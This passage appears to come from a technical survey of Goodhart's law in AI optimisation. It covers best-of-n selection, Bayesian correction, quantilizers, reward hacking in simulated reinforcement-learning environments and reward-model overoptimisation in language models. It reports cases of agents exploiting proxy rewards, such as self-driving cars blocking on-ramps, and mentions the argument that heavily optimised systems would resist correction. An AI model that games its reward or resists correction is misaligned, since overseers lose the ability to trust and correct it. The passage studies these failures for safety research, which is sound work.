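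The reward in this theorem is the proxy, so the bound limits how high scores can go but doesn't guarantee that the goal improves. Suppose that true values follow a standard bell curve and that the chance of an independent error above x is e^(−√x), which has θ = 1/2. Going from 1,000 candidates to a million raises the winner's expected score from about 58 to about 209, well within the bound, but lowers the winner's expected true value from about 0.08 to about 0.04.

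This is consistent with Kwa and colleagues' results. They show that some model can combine a tiny KL divergence with an enormous reward, but best-of-n isn't such a model. Their theorem about plain selection still applies to best-of-n, and it implies that the goal returns to average under this kind of error.

Best-of-n does have one advantage, since it uses only the ranking of the scores. In an experiment, Zhang and colleagues made rewards heavy-tailed by raising their absolute values to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping the sign. Under a KL penalty, a stronger reward model's rating of the outputs first rose and then collapsed. The same transformation would not affect best-of-n, because every output keeps its place in the ranking. A penalty based on Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in an output's probability more heavily than KL does, largely prevented the collapse.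 But the guarantee Zhang and colleagues prove for that penalty is also a limit on the proxy.

### Finding the breaking point in advance

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws a policy conclusion from the work of El-Mhamdi and his co-authors. Nobody can write down everything that developers want from a general-purpose AI system, so the training objective leaves some of it out, and imperfect training adds further error. Whether more optimisation helps or harms depends on how the tail of this error compares with the tail of the goal. The paper argues that if nobody can express the goal mathematically, developers can't know those tails, so they can't predict when more optimisation will start to do harm. It concludes that they must limit optimisation, for instance by stopping training early with a safety margin or restricting the model's capacity. The paper acknowledges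 that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions, but calls the harmful regime a "plausible default".

They are right that good results so far guarantee little about stronger optimisation. Gui and colleagues prove that if a proxy goes wrong only within a top fraction of scores, the defect has little effect on best-of-n until n approaches one divided by that fraction. With the glitching instrument, someone who checked 100 candidates would see perfect agreement between score and true value nine times out of ten.

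But people can often judge an output without being able to define what makes it good. Gui and colleagues used answers already marked right or wrong, chose a limit on n from half the data and tested it on the other half. In the six bad pairings, the limits raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points compared with always taking the best of 32. A simpler check predicted about as well where a limit would help: how often the reward model ranks a right answer above a wrong one. So people can sometimes find the n beyond which answers get worse before they deploy a system, at least for tasks with checkable answers and batches no larger than those they have tested.

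Finding it without marked answers requires assumptions about the tails. Yano and colleagues fit two bell curves to the scores and treat the one with the higher average as the right answers. They estimate that wrong answers catch up at around

n = exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

With averages one point apart and standard deviations that differ by 0.3, this gives about 260 candidates. If the standard deviations differ by 0.2, it gives about 270,000, so a small error in estimating that difference can change the result a thousandfold. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) instead estimates the tail of the reward scores for each prompt and adjusts how cautiously it selects. It's impossible to tell from scores alone whether the top answers are good, though, and a simple measure of the spread of the top scores predicted failures poorly in Gui and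 colleagues' data.

The case for treating harm as the default is weaker. In the theorems with independent errors, outcomes return to the average, and worse-than-average outcomes require a particular kind of dependence. That dependence may be common in general-purpose systems, but Maier and colleagues argue this informally, by pointing to the many things an objective leaves out.

Not knowing the breaking point also isn't enough to decide where to put a limit. With the glitching instrument, a selector who can examine at most a few thousand candidates should stop at about 150, because going on to 3,000 would lose more than half of the gain. But a selector who can examine a million should continue, because the winner would be worth about 3.2 instead of 2.3. Maier and colleagues' case for a limit relies on their further claim that heavily optimised AI systems would resist correction, making overshooting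 irreversible. If that is true, a cautious limit makes sense even when it sacrifices real gains, but the tail theorems don't establish that claim. For best-of-n, Gui and colleagues recommend the more modest rule of never extrapolating a rising curve beyond the largest batch that someone has checked.

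## Decision-makers that allow for error in their own proxy

The selectors discussed so far choose the option with the highest score. A more careful selector could treat each score as evidence about the goal, work out how far off the score is likely to be, and choose the option with the best corrected estimate. If this always worked, Goodhart's law would apply only to decision-makers that don't allow for error in their proxy.

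### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes an analyst who estimates the value of three projects that are all worth zero. The errors in the estimates are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that project and believes the estimate is disappointed by 0.85 on average.

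This disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, though more slowly than the paper reported. Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) fixes a mistake in the paper's simulations and raises the figure from 0.22 to 0.54 for projects one standard deviation apart. At that spacing, the analyst picks the best project 73% of the time.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. It combines each score with a prior, which is what the decision-maker believed about the option before seeing the score. When goal and error are independent and bell-shaped, the corrected estimate is

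prior mean + α × (score − prior mean), where α = Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(error))

The factor α is the slope b from the regression formula, except that each option now has its own. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and there are two options:

| Option | Score | Error variance | α | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 1/5 | 0.6 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 2/3 | 1.33 |

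A has the higher score, but B is the better choice. If both errors had a variance of 4, the corrected estimates would be 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The decision-maker would still choose A, as it would using the raw scores, but would expect a value of 0.6 instead of 3.

The corrected estimate, unlike the score, stays accurate on average after selection. A score is right on average for a given true value, but the decision-maker knows only the scores. The corrected estimate is the average true value given those scores. Since the choice depends only on the scores, the estimate is still right on average for whichever option is chosen. *AISC team report* (2023), from the research programme AI Safety Camp, makes this argument and concludes that a decision-maker with ideal beliefs can do no better than maximise the corrected estimate. The chosen option is still worse on average than the best in the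 batch, as with any imperfect ranking.

The correction matters most when some errors are much larger than others. *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), a blog post by titotal, simulates a charity evaluator ranking 15 well-evidenced programmes and 15 speculative ones by estimated lives saved. True effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives in both groups, but the errors had a standard deviation of 50 for the well-evidenced programmes and 200 for the speculative ones. In 93% of runs a speculative programme had the highest estimate, and it was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative programmes saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the highest estimate overall. Multiplying the well-evidenced estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2 before ranking them, as the formula requires, saved even more.

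A real evaluator doesn't know these multipliers. It has only estimates, which mix true differences with errors, and it has to guess the spread of each. In the two-option example, A becomes the better choice again if its true error variance is below 1.25. The charity evaluator GiveWell multiplies its estimates for deworming by 0.13 because of doubts about the main study, but makes no explicit correction for the optimizer's curse. titotal isn't fully convinced by GiveWell's reasons for omitting one, but accepts that a badly estimated correction could make things worse.

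### When the shape of the error is unknown

When errors aren't bell-shaped, the correction can reorder the options as well as rescale their scores. The AISC team considered errors whose standard deviation varied at random from option to option. Very high scores were then mostly error, and the expected true value fell back towards the average. A decision-maker who knew this would choose an option with a more moderate score.

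The instrument that adds 100 points to one candidate in 1,000 is an even clearer case. A decision-maker that knows about the glitch sees a score of 101 and infers a true value of about 1. It therefore picks the best candidate, however large the batch is.

Now suppose the decision-maker knows that the variance of the errors is about 10 but assumes they follow a bell curve. It multiplies every score by about 0.09, so a glitched candidate with a true value of 0 gets an estimate of about 9 and still beats everyone else. The decision-maker allows for exactly the right amount of error, but its choices don't improve because it doesn't consider the possibility of a glitch.

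### Armstrong's case for uncertainty

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued that the Bayesian approach also works when nobody can state the goal. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018), he describes an agent with a budget of 1,000 to spend on 1,005 things that people might care about. The agent knows five that people do care about. People also care about 100 of the other 1,000, but the agent doesn't know which. Spending has diminishing returns because the amount achieved is the square root of the amount spent.

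An agent that maximises the average of the five known items spends 200 on each, scores about 14 on each and neglects everything else. Armstrong's agent maximises the expected average over all 105 items that people care about. If all items are equally easy to improve, it spends about 67 on each known item and 0.67 on each other item. This raises the average over the 105 items from 0.67 to 1.17, even though the agent never learns which of the other items matter.

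The agent still neglects items that take a lot of resources to improve. Armstrong therefore changes the goal to the lowest value among the 105 items, to represent the belief that losing any one of them would be very bad. Suppose 40 of the uncertain items take 40 times as many resources to improve as the others. The chance that people care about none of those 40 is under 2%, so the agent has to raise nearly everything to the same level, about 0.62. As a result, the five items it was sure about end up with much lower values.

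Armstrong later wrote that if we account properly for all our uncertainty, "there no longer remains a Goodhart problem at all".

### Demski's reply

Abram Demski quotes that line in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) and disagrees with it. He also withdraws his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats regressional Goodhart.

Demski first argues that a weighted mixture of slightly wrong goals is itself a slightly wrong goal. It may withstand more optimisation than any one of them, but he sees no reason why it wouldn't eventually break. Uncertainty encourages an agent to hedge, but only weakly. Suppose every candidate goal runs from 0 to 1 and the true one has a probability of 0.3. A plan that is perfect for the true goal and worthless for the others scores 0.3, so it loses to a plan that does the reverse, which scores 0.7. In the worst case, the true goal needs a probability above one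 half to be sure of having any influence. Demski accepts that this is pessimistic, since plausible candidates would agree about many things.

Armstrong answered that the one-half threshold applies only if the value of the true goal is roughly proportional to the resources spent on it. *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) contrasts linear and diminishing returns. Suppose an agent divides 100 units between two goals with probabilities of 90% and 10%. With linear returns, it spends everything on the more likely goal. With square-root returns, it spends about 1.2 units on the less likely one, which achieves 11% of that goal's maximum.

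Many things people want do have diminishing returns. But this answer works only if the agent can divide its effort, and Demski's worst case is a single plan that serves the wrong goals at the expense of the right one. Demski was also reluctant to rely on assumptions about resources. His example is an agent that thinks it equally likely that it should make paperclips or staples. If objects that serve as both are inefficient, it will gamble on whichever takes fewer resources to make and ignore the other.

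An agent gives no resources to a goal that isn't on its list, whatever kind of returns it faces. Bayesian guarantees usually require realizability, the assumption that at least one of the hypotheses is true. Demski doubts that this holds for an agent that is a small part of the world it's trying to model. Armstrong agreed that his approach needs realizability, and proposed to build it in by defining the goal as whatever results from a specified process for turning observations of people into preferences. If the set of possible results is large enough, it contains the right answer by definition. He added that the agent doesn't have to foresee every problem, as long as it would recognise one when it encountered it.

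Defining the goal this way puts it on the list, but people might still reject what the process produces. In that case the process is itself an imperfect proxy, and the difference between the process's output and what people want is an error the agent has no reason to correct. Demski's own doubt was that people "don't really have a utility function, not exactly".

He thinks calibration deals with regressional Goodhart better than Bayesian updating does. A calibrated system's estimates have no predictable error, so options it values at 5 are worth 5 on average. A Bayesian whose hypotheses are all wrong can keep overestimating forever, whereas a system that learns to be calibrated eventually corrects itself. But it can only learn from cases it has seen. With the glitching instrument, it would soon have thousands of records for scores near 1 and perhaps none for scores near 100. Strong optimisation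 makes this worse because it selects the options that look best according to the system's own beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant had asked in *Embedded Agency* whether anyone could rely on a prior to reveal problems in proposals designed to look good under that same prior.

Armstrong is right about ideal beliefs, but an actual system has to use estimated ones. The AISC team notes that the estimate of the goal then becomes a proxy for the ideal estimate, so maximising it makes Goodhart's law apply again one level up. They hope the remaining error is smaller, but doubt that further layers of uncertainty would help. In *Approximately Bayesian Reasoning*, Roger Dearnaley suggests subtracting a margin for calculation error from every option's estimate, about two standard deviations when there are 40 options and five when there are 200,000. This penalises options with less reliable estimates, provided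 the system can judge how large its errors tend to be.

### Quantilizers

Another approach limits how hard the system optimises, as early stopping does, and leaves the estimates unchanged. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions people would take in the same situation, weighted by how often they would take them. It ranks these actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to the original weights.

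Let D(a) be the probability of an action under the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q, so dividing each by q makes them add up to 1 again. All other actions get a probability of zero. For every action, therefore,

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Adding this up over all the actions that would cause some harm gives

P(harm under the quantilizer) ≤ P(harm under the trusted distribution) / q

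With q = 0.01, the quantilizer is at most 100 times as likely to cause harm as people acting normally. If they would cause a disaster once in a million decisions, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000. The bound holds even if every disastrous action is in the top 1%, and nobody has to know which actions those are.

A KL penalty doesn't cap how much more likely a model can make a particular output. In the example based on Kwa and colleagues' proof, the model with a tiny KL divergence made certain outputs 10 trillion times as likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a much larger divergence but can't make any output more than 100 times as likely.

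The price is a lower proxy score. If scores under the trusted distribution follow a bell curve, the trade-off looks like this:

| q | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Harm becomes at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0 | no more likely |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 10 times as likely |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 100 times as likely |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1,000 times as likely |

Each further tenfold increase in the cap brings a smaller gain. The quantilizer also never takes an action absent from the trusted distribution, which rules out new plans, whether brilliant or disastrous.

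Taylor proved that no other method with the same cap achieves a higher average proxy score. Best-of-n also has a cap. Each of the n draws has probability D(a) of being action a, so the winner is a with probability at most n × D(a). Best-of-100 therefore has the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 0.01, and its average proxy score is slightly lower, at 2.51.

### What the bound assumes

The bound helps only if harmful actions are already rare in the trusted distribution. If one trusted action in 100 is harmful, the bound for q = 0.01 is 100%, which gives no protection. Best-of-32 could make programs worse in Gui and colleagues' 2026 tests, despite its cap, because wrong programs were already common. Demski and Garrabrant ask where trusted distributions would come from, and warn that lowering q may seem to improve performance until it suddenly fails.

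The bound also covers only a single choice. If a quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes ten choices, it can make a particular sequence of actions up to 100^10 times as likely, even though each choice stays within the cap. Designers can avoid this by quantilizing over whole plans, but then they need a trusted distribution of plans.

A limit on harm guarantees good overall performance only if the proxy can't greatly underrate an action, as Ryan Carey explains in *When to use quantilization*. Suppose half the trusted actions are worth 1,000 more than their scores and the other half 1,000 less, so the errors average to zero. If the bad half scores slightly higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always picks from it and loses 1,000. When hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only imitating the trusted distribution has any guarantee.

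Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested approximate quantilizers in three simulated games, with recordings of human play as the trusted distribution. Systems trained only to maximise the proxy failed in all three. For instance, a hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward fell over. The quantilizers always did better than these systems, but they clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, one of which was pinball, the only game that met the conditions for Taylor's guarantee.

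### Which variants each design prevents

| Variant | Bayesian correction | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | removes the overstatement if its beliefs about the error are right; leaves the shortfall | limits the overstatement; leaves the shortfall |
| Extremal | removes it only if the hypotheses cover unfamiliar cases | reduces it if harmful extremes are rare in the trusted distribution |
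| Causal | removes it only if the causal model is right | reduces it for unusual interventions; leaves it for common ones |
| Adversarial | leaves it unless the system also models the opponent | reduces it if the opponent can't change the trusted distribution |

A correction based on past scores can't prevent causal failure, because the past relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds once the system intervenes. Manheim, commenting on Demski's essay, argued that uncertainty over several metrics can still help, because improving a real cause of the goal should raise most of them, while faking one leaves the others unchanged. This seems right if at least one metric is hard to fake, though as Demski said, making an agent try to satisfy them all requires further assumptions.

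How often a quantilizer chooses a bad intervention depends on how common that intervention already is. Suppose some teachers raise marks by dictating the answers, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 imitates a teacher picked at random from the top 1% by marks. If one teacher in 10,000 dictates answers, the quantilizer will do so at most 1% of the time. If one in 100 does, and those teachers get the best marks, it will do so every time.

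Armstrong conceded that his model doesn't really handle adversaries. Demski thinks defeating them seems to require some randomness, as it often does in game theory. A quantilizer provides that randomness. If an opponent can plant one trap among a million equally likely actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it each time it acts. But if the trusted distribution comes from people who know how the system will use it, they can make the trap as common as they like.

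## Reinforcement learning in small simulated environments

A quantilizer stays close to trusted behaviour, but ordinary reinforcement learning has no such limit. Researchers usually can't check exactly how the lack of a limit affects the intended goal, but in a small simulated environment they can write two reward functions, treat one as the true reward, train on the other and count how often Goodhart's law holds.

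A policy's return is the total reward it earns on average. Suppose a system can choose among three policies:

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0.3 |

The system picks each policy with probability proportional to exp(b × proxy return), so a larger b means stronger optimisation and a higher average proxy return. At b = 0 the system picks uniformly at random, and its average true return is 0.43. This rises to about 0.54 at b = 2, mainly because the system has almost stopped picking A, which is bad on both measures. As b increases further, the system picks C more often and B less often, and the average true return falls to 0.38 at b = 10 and towards 0.3 in the limit.

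If we lower C's proxy return to 0.7, the proxy still overrates C by 0.4, but the true return no longer drops and instead climbs to 1. The end result depends only on whether the error is large enough to put C ahead of B. Along the way, the true return rises whenever the proxy and true returns are positively correlated across the policies, with each policy weighted by how often the system currently picks it. With C's original proxy return, that correlation starts positive and turns negative at about b = 2.2.

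*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a theorem that, under very general conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation gets stronger. This can't hold for every set of policies. Take four policies with proxy and true returns of (0, 0), (0.9, 1), (0.99, 0) and (1, 1), and choose each with probability proportional to exp(b × proxy return), so that a higher b means stronger optimisation. The average true return rises from 0.5 at b = 0 to 0.63 at b = 3, falls to 0.58 at b = 20 and then climbs towards 1, so a fall in true return doesn't prove that the best point has passed.

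### How often the true return falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, ran this kind of experiment on a large scale. Their environments were Markov decision processes, which have a set of states, a set of actions, fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. There were four kinds:

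- grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, which the agent crosses one square at a time
- grids with a cliff along one edge, where an agent walking beside it may slip
- environments with 2 to 512 states and random transition probabilities
- branching trees

For each environment, they drew two random reward functions and treated one as the true reward. They then blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies, ranging from close to the true reward to unrelated to it.

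They also set optimisation strength in two ways. One method gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly, then shrinks it. The other calculates the best return available after each action and applies the exponential rule from the three-policy example to each decision in turn. Both methods range from random behaviour to the best policy for the proxy.

This produced 30,400 data points, each following one proxy through a range of optimisation strengths. In 19.3% of them the true return ended below an earlier peak, though most of the drops were small. The choice of method made little difference. In a further set of random environments, the average loss grew from about 0.3% of the gap between the worst and best policies to about 1% as the discount factor rose from 0 towards 1, so short-sighted agents lost less. Losses were also larger, and the peak came earlier, when the proxy was further from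 the true reward. The number of states had no significant effect, which gives some reason to expect drops in larger environments too.

The 19.3% includes any drop, however small, and depends on the mix of proxies, so it isn't a general rate. A sample with more proxies close to the true reward would probably have produced fewer drops.

### Why the true return turns

Karwowski and colleagues explain the drops geometrically. A policy's visit count for a state and action is the average number of times it takes that action in that state, with later visits counting for less. The policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by the visit count. We can therefore treat a policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and a reward function as a direction. The return measures how far the point lies in that direction.

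The possible points form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, usually in many more than three dimensions. It has faces because no visit count can be negative. Its corners are deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. For any given reward, at least one of these policies is optimal.

Training roughly follows the path that increases the proxy fastest. In a two-dimensional example viewed from above, the proxy points north and the true reward points 60 degrees east of north. Starting in the middle, the path runs due north, and each metre gains half a metre of true return. The path then hits a wall and slides along it, heading 60 degrees west of north. Each metre along the wall gains half a metre of proxy but loses half a metre of true return, because the path now runs at 120 degrees to the true direction.

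If the true reward pointed only 20 degrees east of north, the angle between it and the path along the wall would be 80 degrees, and the true return would keep rising, though more slowly. The true return would also keep rising if the wall turned the path east instead of west.

In higher dimensions, the path hits one face after another and may turn at each. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy return gained per unit of distance never increases along the path. Later stretches therefore run closer to perpendicular to the proxy reward, so a smaller disagreement between the proxy and the true reward is enough to make the true return fall. This is why drops become more likely as optimisation continues, and less likely when the proxy is close to the true reward.

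The failure is extremal because proxy and true return rise together in the interior of the polytope but diverge at its boundary. It is also regressional because the policy with the highest proxy return tends to be one whose true return the proxy overestimates, like C. No part of the failure is adversarial, since the agents in these environments don't model the designer.

A small angle can still be unsafe. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an environment with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a state worth 0. To reach a valuable goal state, it has to pass through an intermediate state worth −1, where it can also choose to stay. Reaching the goal sends it back to the first state.

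Suppose the goal is worth 20 and the agent has a 1 in 15 chance of leaving the common state at each step. A full loop then takes 17 steps on average and earns 19, or about 1.12 per step. Now suppose the designer mistakenly treats the intermediate state as an end in itself and gives it a reward of 1.5. Under this proxy, the loop earns about 1.26 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 1.5. The best policy for the proxy stays there forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

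The two reward functions are only about 6 degrees apart. Because the agent can't visit the goal often, the polytope is nearly flat on top, and a slight tilt moves its highest point from one end to the other.

### Stopping before the turn

The geometry also provides a rule for stopping early. Let θ be the largest angle the designer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop as soon as

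(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's reward vector)

The distance and the length are measured within the space that contains the polytope. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, up to this point, the true return cannot have fallen for any true reward within θ of the proxy. If the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases, as on the steepest path, the rule also picks the point on the path with the highest worst-case true return.

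In the example with the wall, the proxy's vector has a length of 1 and moving along the wall gains 0.5 per metre. If θ is 60 degrees, the threshold is 0.87, so training stops at the wall. If θ is 20 degrees, the threshold is 0.34, so training continues. Both decisions are right if the true reward points east of north. But the rule uses only the size of the disagreement, not its direction. If the true reward pointed 60 degrees *west* of north, the path along the wall would run in exactly that direction, and stopping at the wall would forfeit the part of the path where the true reward rises fastest.

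In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop but reduced the true reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smallest with random transitions, where the median was about 0.1%, and largest on the cliff grids, where the median was over 40%. Ignoring the rule therefore gave more true reward on average in every kind of environment. Following the rule makes sense only when a drop would be much worse than a missed gain.

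The rule also requires a correct θ, which the experimenters could calculate because they had written the true reward. If the real angle is larger than θ, the rule may give no protection at all. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that designers who have a resource-intensive way to check the true reward could improve the proxy when the rule tells them to stop, then continue training. They prove that this reaches the best policy if the improved proxies keep getting closer to the true reward.

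### Proxies that never misrank two policies

A designer might prefer a proxy that needs no stopping rule. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if it never ranks two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. A tie under either the proxy or the true reward does not make the proxy hackable.

One example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable, even though it gives no reward for the kitchen. Whenever one set of rooms scores higher than another under this proxy, the higher-scoring set contains at least as many rooms.

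This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one plan cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. The proxy scores the first plan higher, by 1 to 0.9, but the owner prefers the second, by 1.9 to 1.

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward unhackable if increasing it never lowers the true reward. They prove that if the allowed set includes some policy whose action probabilities can all shift slightly in any direction, every unhackable proxy either ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does or scores them all equally. The result excludes true rewards that score all policies equally. Geometrically, if the directions of the two rewards differ by even one degree, some small change in policy raises one and lowers the other. Allowing only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because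 there is still room for such a change.

With a finite list of policies, a proxy may differ from the true reward without ever reversing the order of two policies. If we rotate the true reward until it is about to reverse a pair, that pair ties, and no other pair is misranked. Skalse and colleagues concluded that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite list of policies that don't all have the same visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly, because if the visit counts all lie on one line, rotating the reward can only preserve the whole ranking, make all the policies tie, or reverse the ranking. The corrected theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, and finding it could require knowing the true reward.

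The 2026 paper also extends the impossibility result to agents that plan using an imperfect model of their environment. The model will always put some pair of policies in the wrong order unless it ranks all policies correctly or gives them all the same value. But guarantees are possible if the designer tolerates small mistakes. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and the model's transition probabilities are never off by more than 1%. With an effective planning horizon of up to 11 steps, the model can't rate one policy more than 1 point above another that is really more than 1 point better. Extending this guarantee to a horizon of 101 steps requires an error of at most 0.01%.

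### Why most proxies caused no drop

Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that almost every imperfect proxy in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments was hackable, yet about four in five caused no drop in true reward. Both can be true because a proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, whereas true reward drops only if training passes through a better policy before reaching a worse one.

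The second version of the three-policy example, where C has a proxy return of 0.7, shows the difference. The proxy ranks A, B and C correctly, but it wrongly ranks C above a coin flip between A and B. The coin flip has a proxy return of only 0.4, but its true return is 0.5, compared with 0.3 for C. The proxy is therefore hackable once the system can mix policies. Stronger optimisation still leads to B, however, and the true return never falls.

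Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts policies with low proxy returns and high true returns, which training is unlikely to find. They give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is unlikely to solve climate change in the process.

A run without a drop isn't necessarily a success, however, because the true return may climb a little and then level off far below its maximum. The theorem shows that designers can't certify an imperfect proxy for all policies, and the experiments measure how often optimizing uncertified proxies with random errors first raised the true return and then lowered it.

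### Proxies that leave something out

Designers tend to reward what they can measure and leave out the rest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, using a goal whose attributes compete for limited resources. In their example, a content recommender affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The designers reward only advertising revenue and engagement quality.

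Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. At first, shifting resources towards revenue and engagement, the two rewarded attributes, raises the total because they are scarce and take few resources to raise. The total peaks at 20, when all four attributes equal 5. Further optimisation raises revenue and engagement to about 7.1 each and reduces the other two to zero. The proxy is then at its maximum, but the total is about 14.1, lower than at the start.

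If the optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum, because otherwise the system could reduce one further to raise the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the true value eventually falls below any given level if two conditions hold. First, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Second, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or has a true value below that level. The second condition holds, for instance, when attributes have suitably diminishing returns.

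Both conditions matter. The recommender's loss is limited because its attributes stop at zero. If resources moved between attributes at a constant rate and were worth the same everywhere, the system could raise revenue forever without lowering the total. When the conditions hold, the failure is causal, because raising the proxy uses up resources that the rest of the goal depends on. The failure doesn't depend on how the optimiser searches, as long as it keeps pushing the proxy towards its maximum.

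Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is to have the system leave the omitted attributes unchanged. A suitably chosen proxy then rises only when the true value does, but it's hard to protect attributes nobody has listed. The second is to keep replacing the proxy. In the example, rewarding revenue and engagement was the right choice until all four attributes reached 5, and designers who stepped in at that point would have kept the whole gain. This method is guaranteed to work only if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people update the proxy. If the system may waste resources, the plan with the best worst-case outcome is to switch it off immediately.

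Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that attributes compete. They consider fixed proxies that score only outcomes, and prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent does worse than one that knows nothing. A proxy that prevented this would have to contain an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. But limiting the agent's capability by the right amount also avoids the catastrophe, and still produces valuable results.

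Much depends on their assumptions that nearly all outcomes are close to worthless, that maximising an arbitrary reward leads to one of these, and that an ignorant agent leaves the present world intact. An untrained robot, for example, just falls over. These assumptions may well hold for a powerful system acting in the real world, but they don't hold in Karwowski and colleagues' random environments, where the starting policy wasn't unusually good. We therefore can't use these small simulations to estimate how likely such a catastrophe is.

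### Staying close to familiar behaviour

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider unhackability too strict and judge a proxy against a base policy, such as typical human driving. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

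They tested this definition on a language model and four simulated tasks: directing traffic, managing a pandemic, giving insulin and watering tomatoes. Unrestricted training on the proxy did worse than the base policy in all five cases. In the traffic task, where the proxy was average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. They took most of these tasks from earlier work on reward hacking, so the results don't indicate how common the problem is.

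One remedy is to penalise the policy for choosing different actions from the base policy, but this failed to improve on the base policy in the insulin and pandemic tasks. Giving slightly less insulin each time looks like a small change in actions, but over many doses it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalised the policy for differing from the base policy in the states and actions it visits. In the insulin task, where returns are negative and higher is better, this gave a true return of about −47,600, compared with −72,600 for the base policy, −599,000 for unrestricted training and −43,400 for training directly on the true reward.

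Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train instead against the worst true reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy. They prove that the true reward improves on the base policy by at least

r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

Here P is the improvement in the proxy, and χ² measures how far the visited states and actions have moved from the base policy's. Improvements are in standard deviations under the base policy. With r = 0.8, a policy with P = 1 and χ² = 1.5 must improve the true reward by at least 0.38. A policy that doubles P to 2 but raises χ² to 16 could lower the true reward by 0.48.

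In five environments, Liu and colleagues' policies had better worst-case returns than policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty. The trainer still has to estimate the correlation r, and the guarantee covers only policies that keep to states and actions the base policy sometimes visits. Elsewhere, the correlation doesn't limit how bad the true reward can be.

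## Language models optimised against a learned reward model

Researchers can't write down the true reward for a language model's answers, as they can in a small simulated environment, and paying people to judge every answer at every stage of optimisation would cost too much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of people.

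This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and its scores served as the goal. A smaller language model wrote two answers to each prompt, and the gold model labelled the one it scored higher as better. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised the language model's answers against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and measured how the gold score changed.

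### Two curves

With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas describe the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

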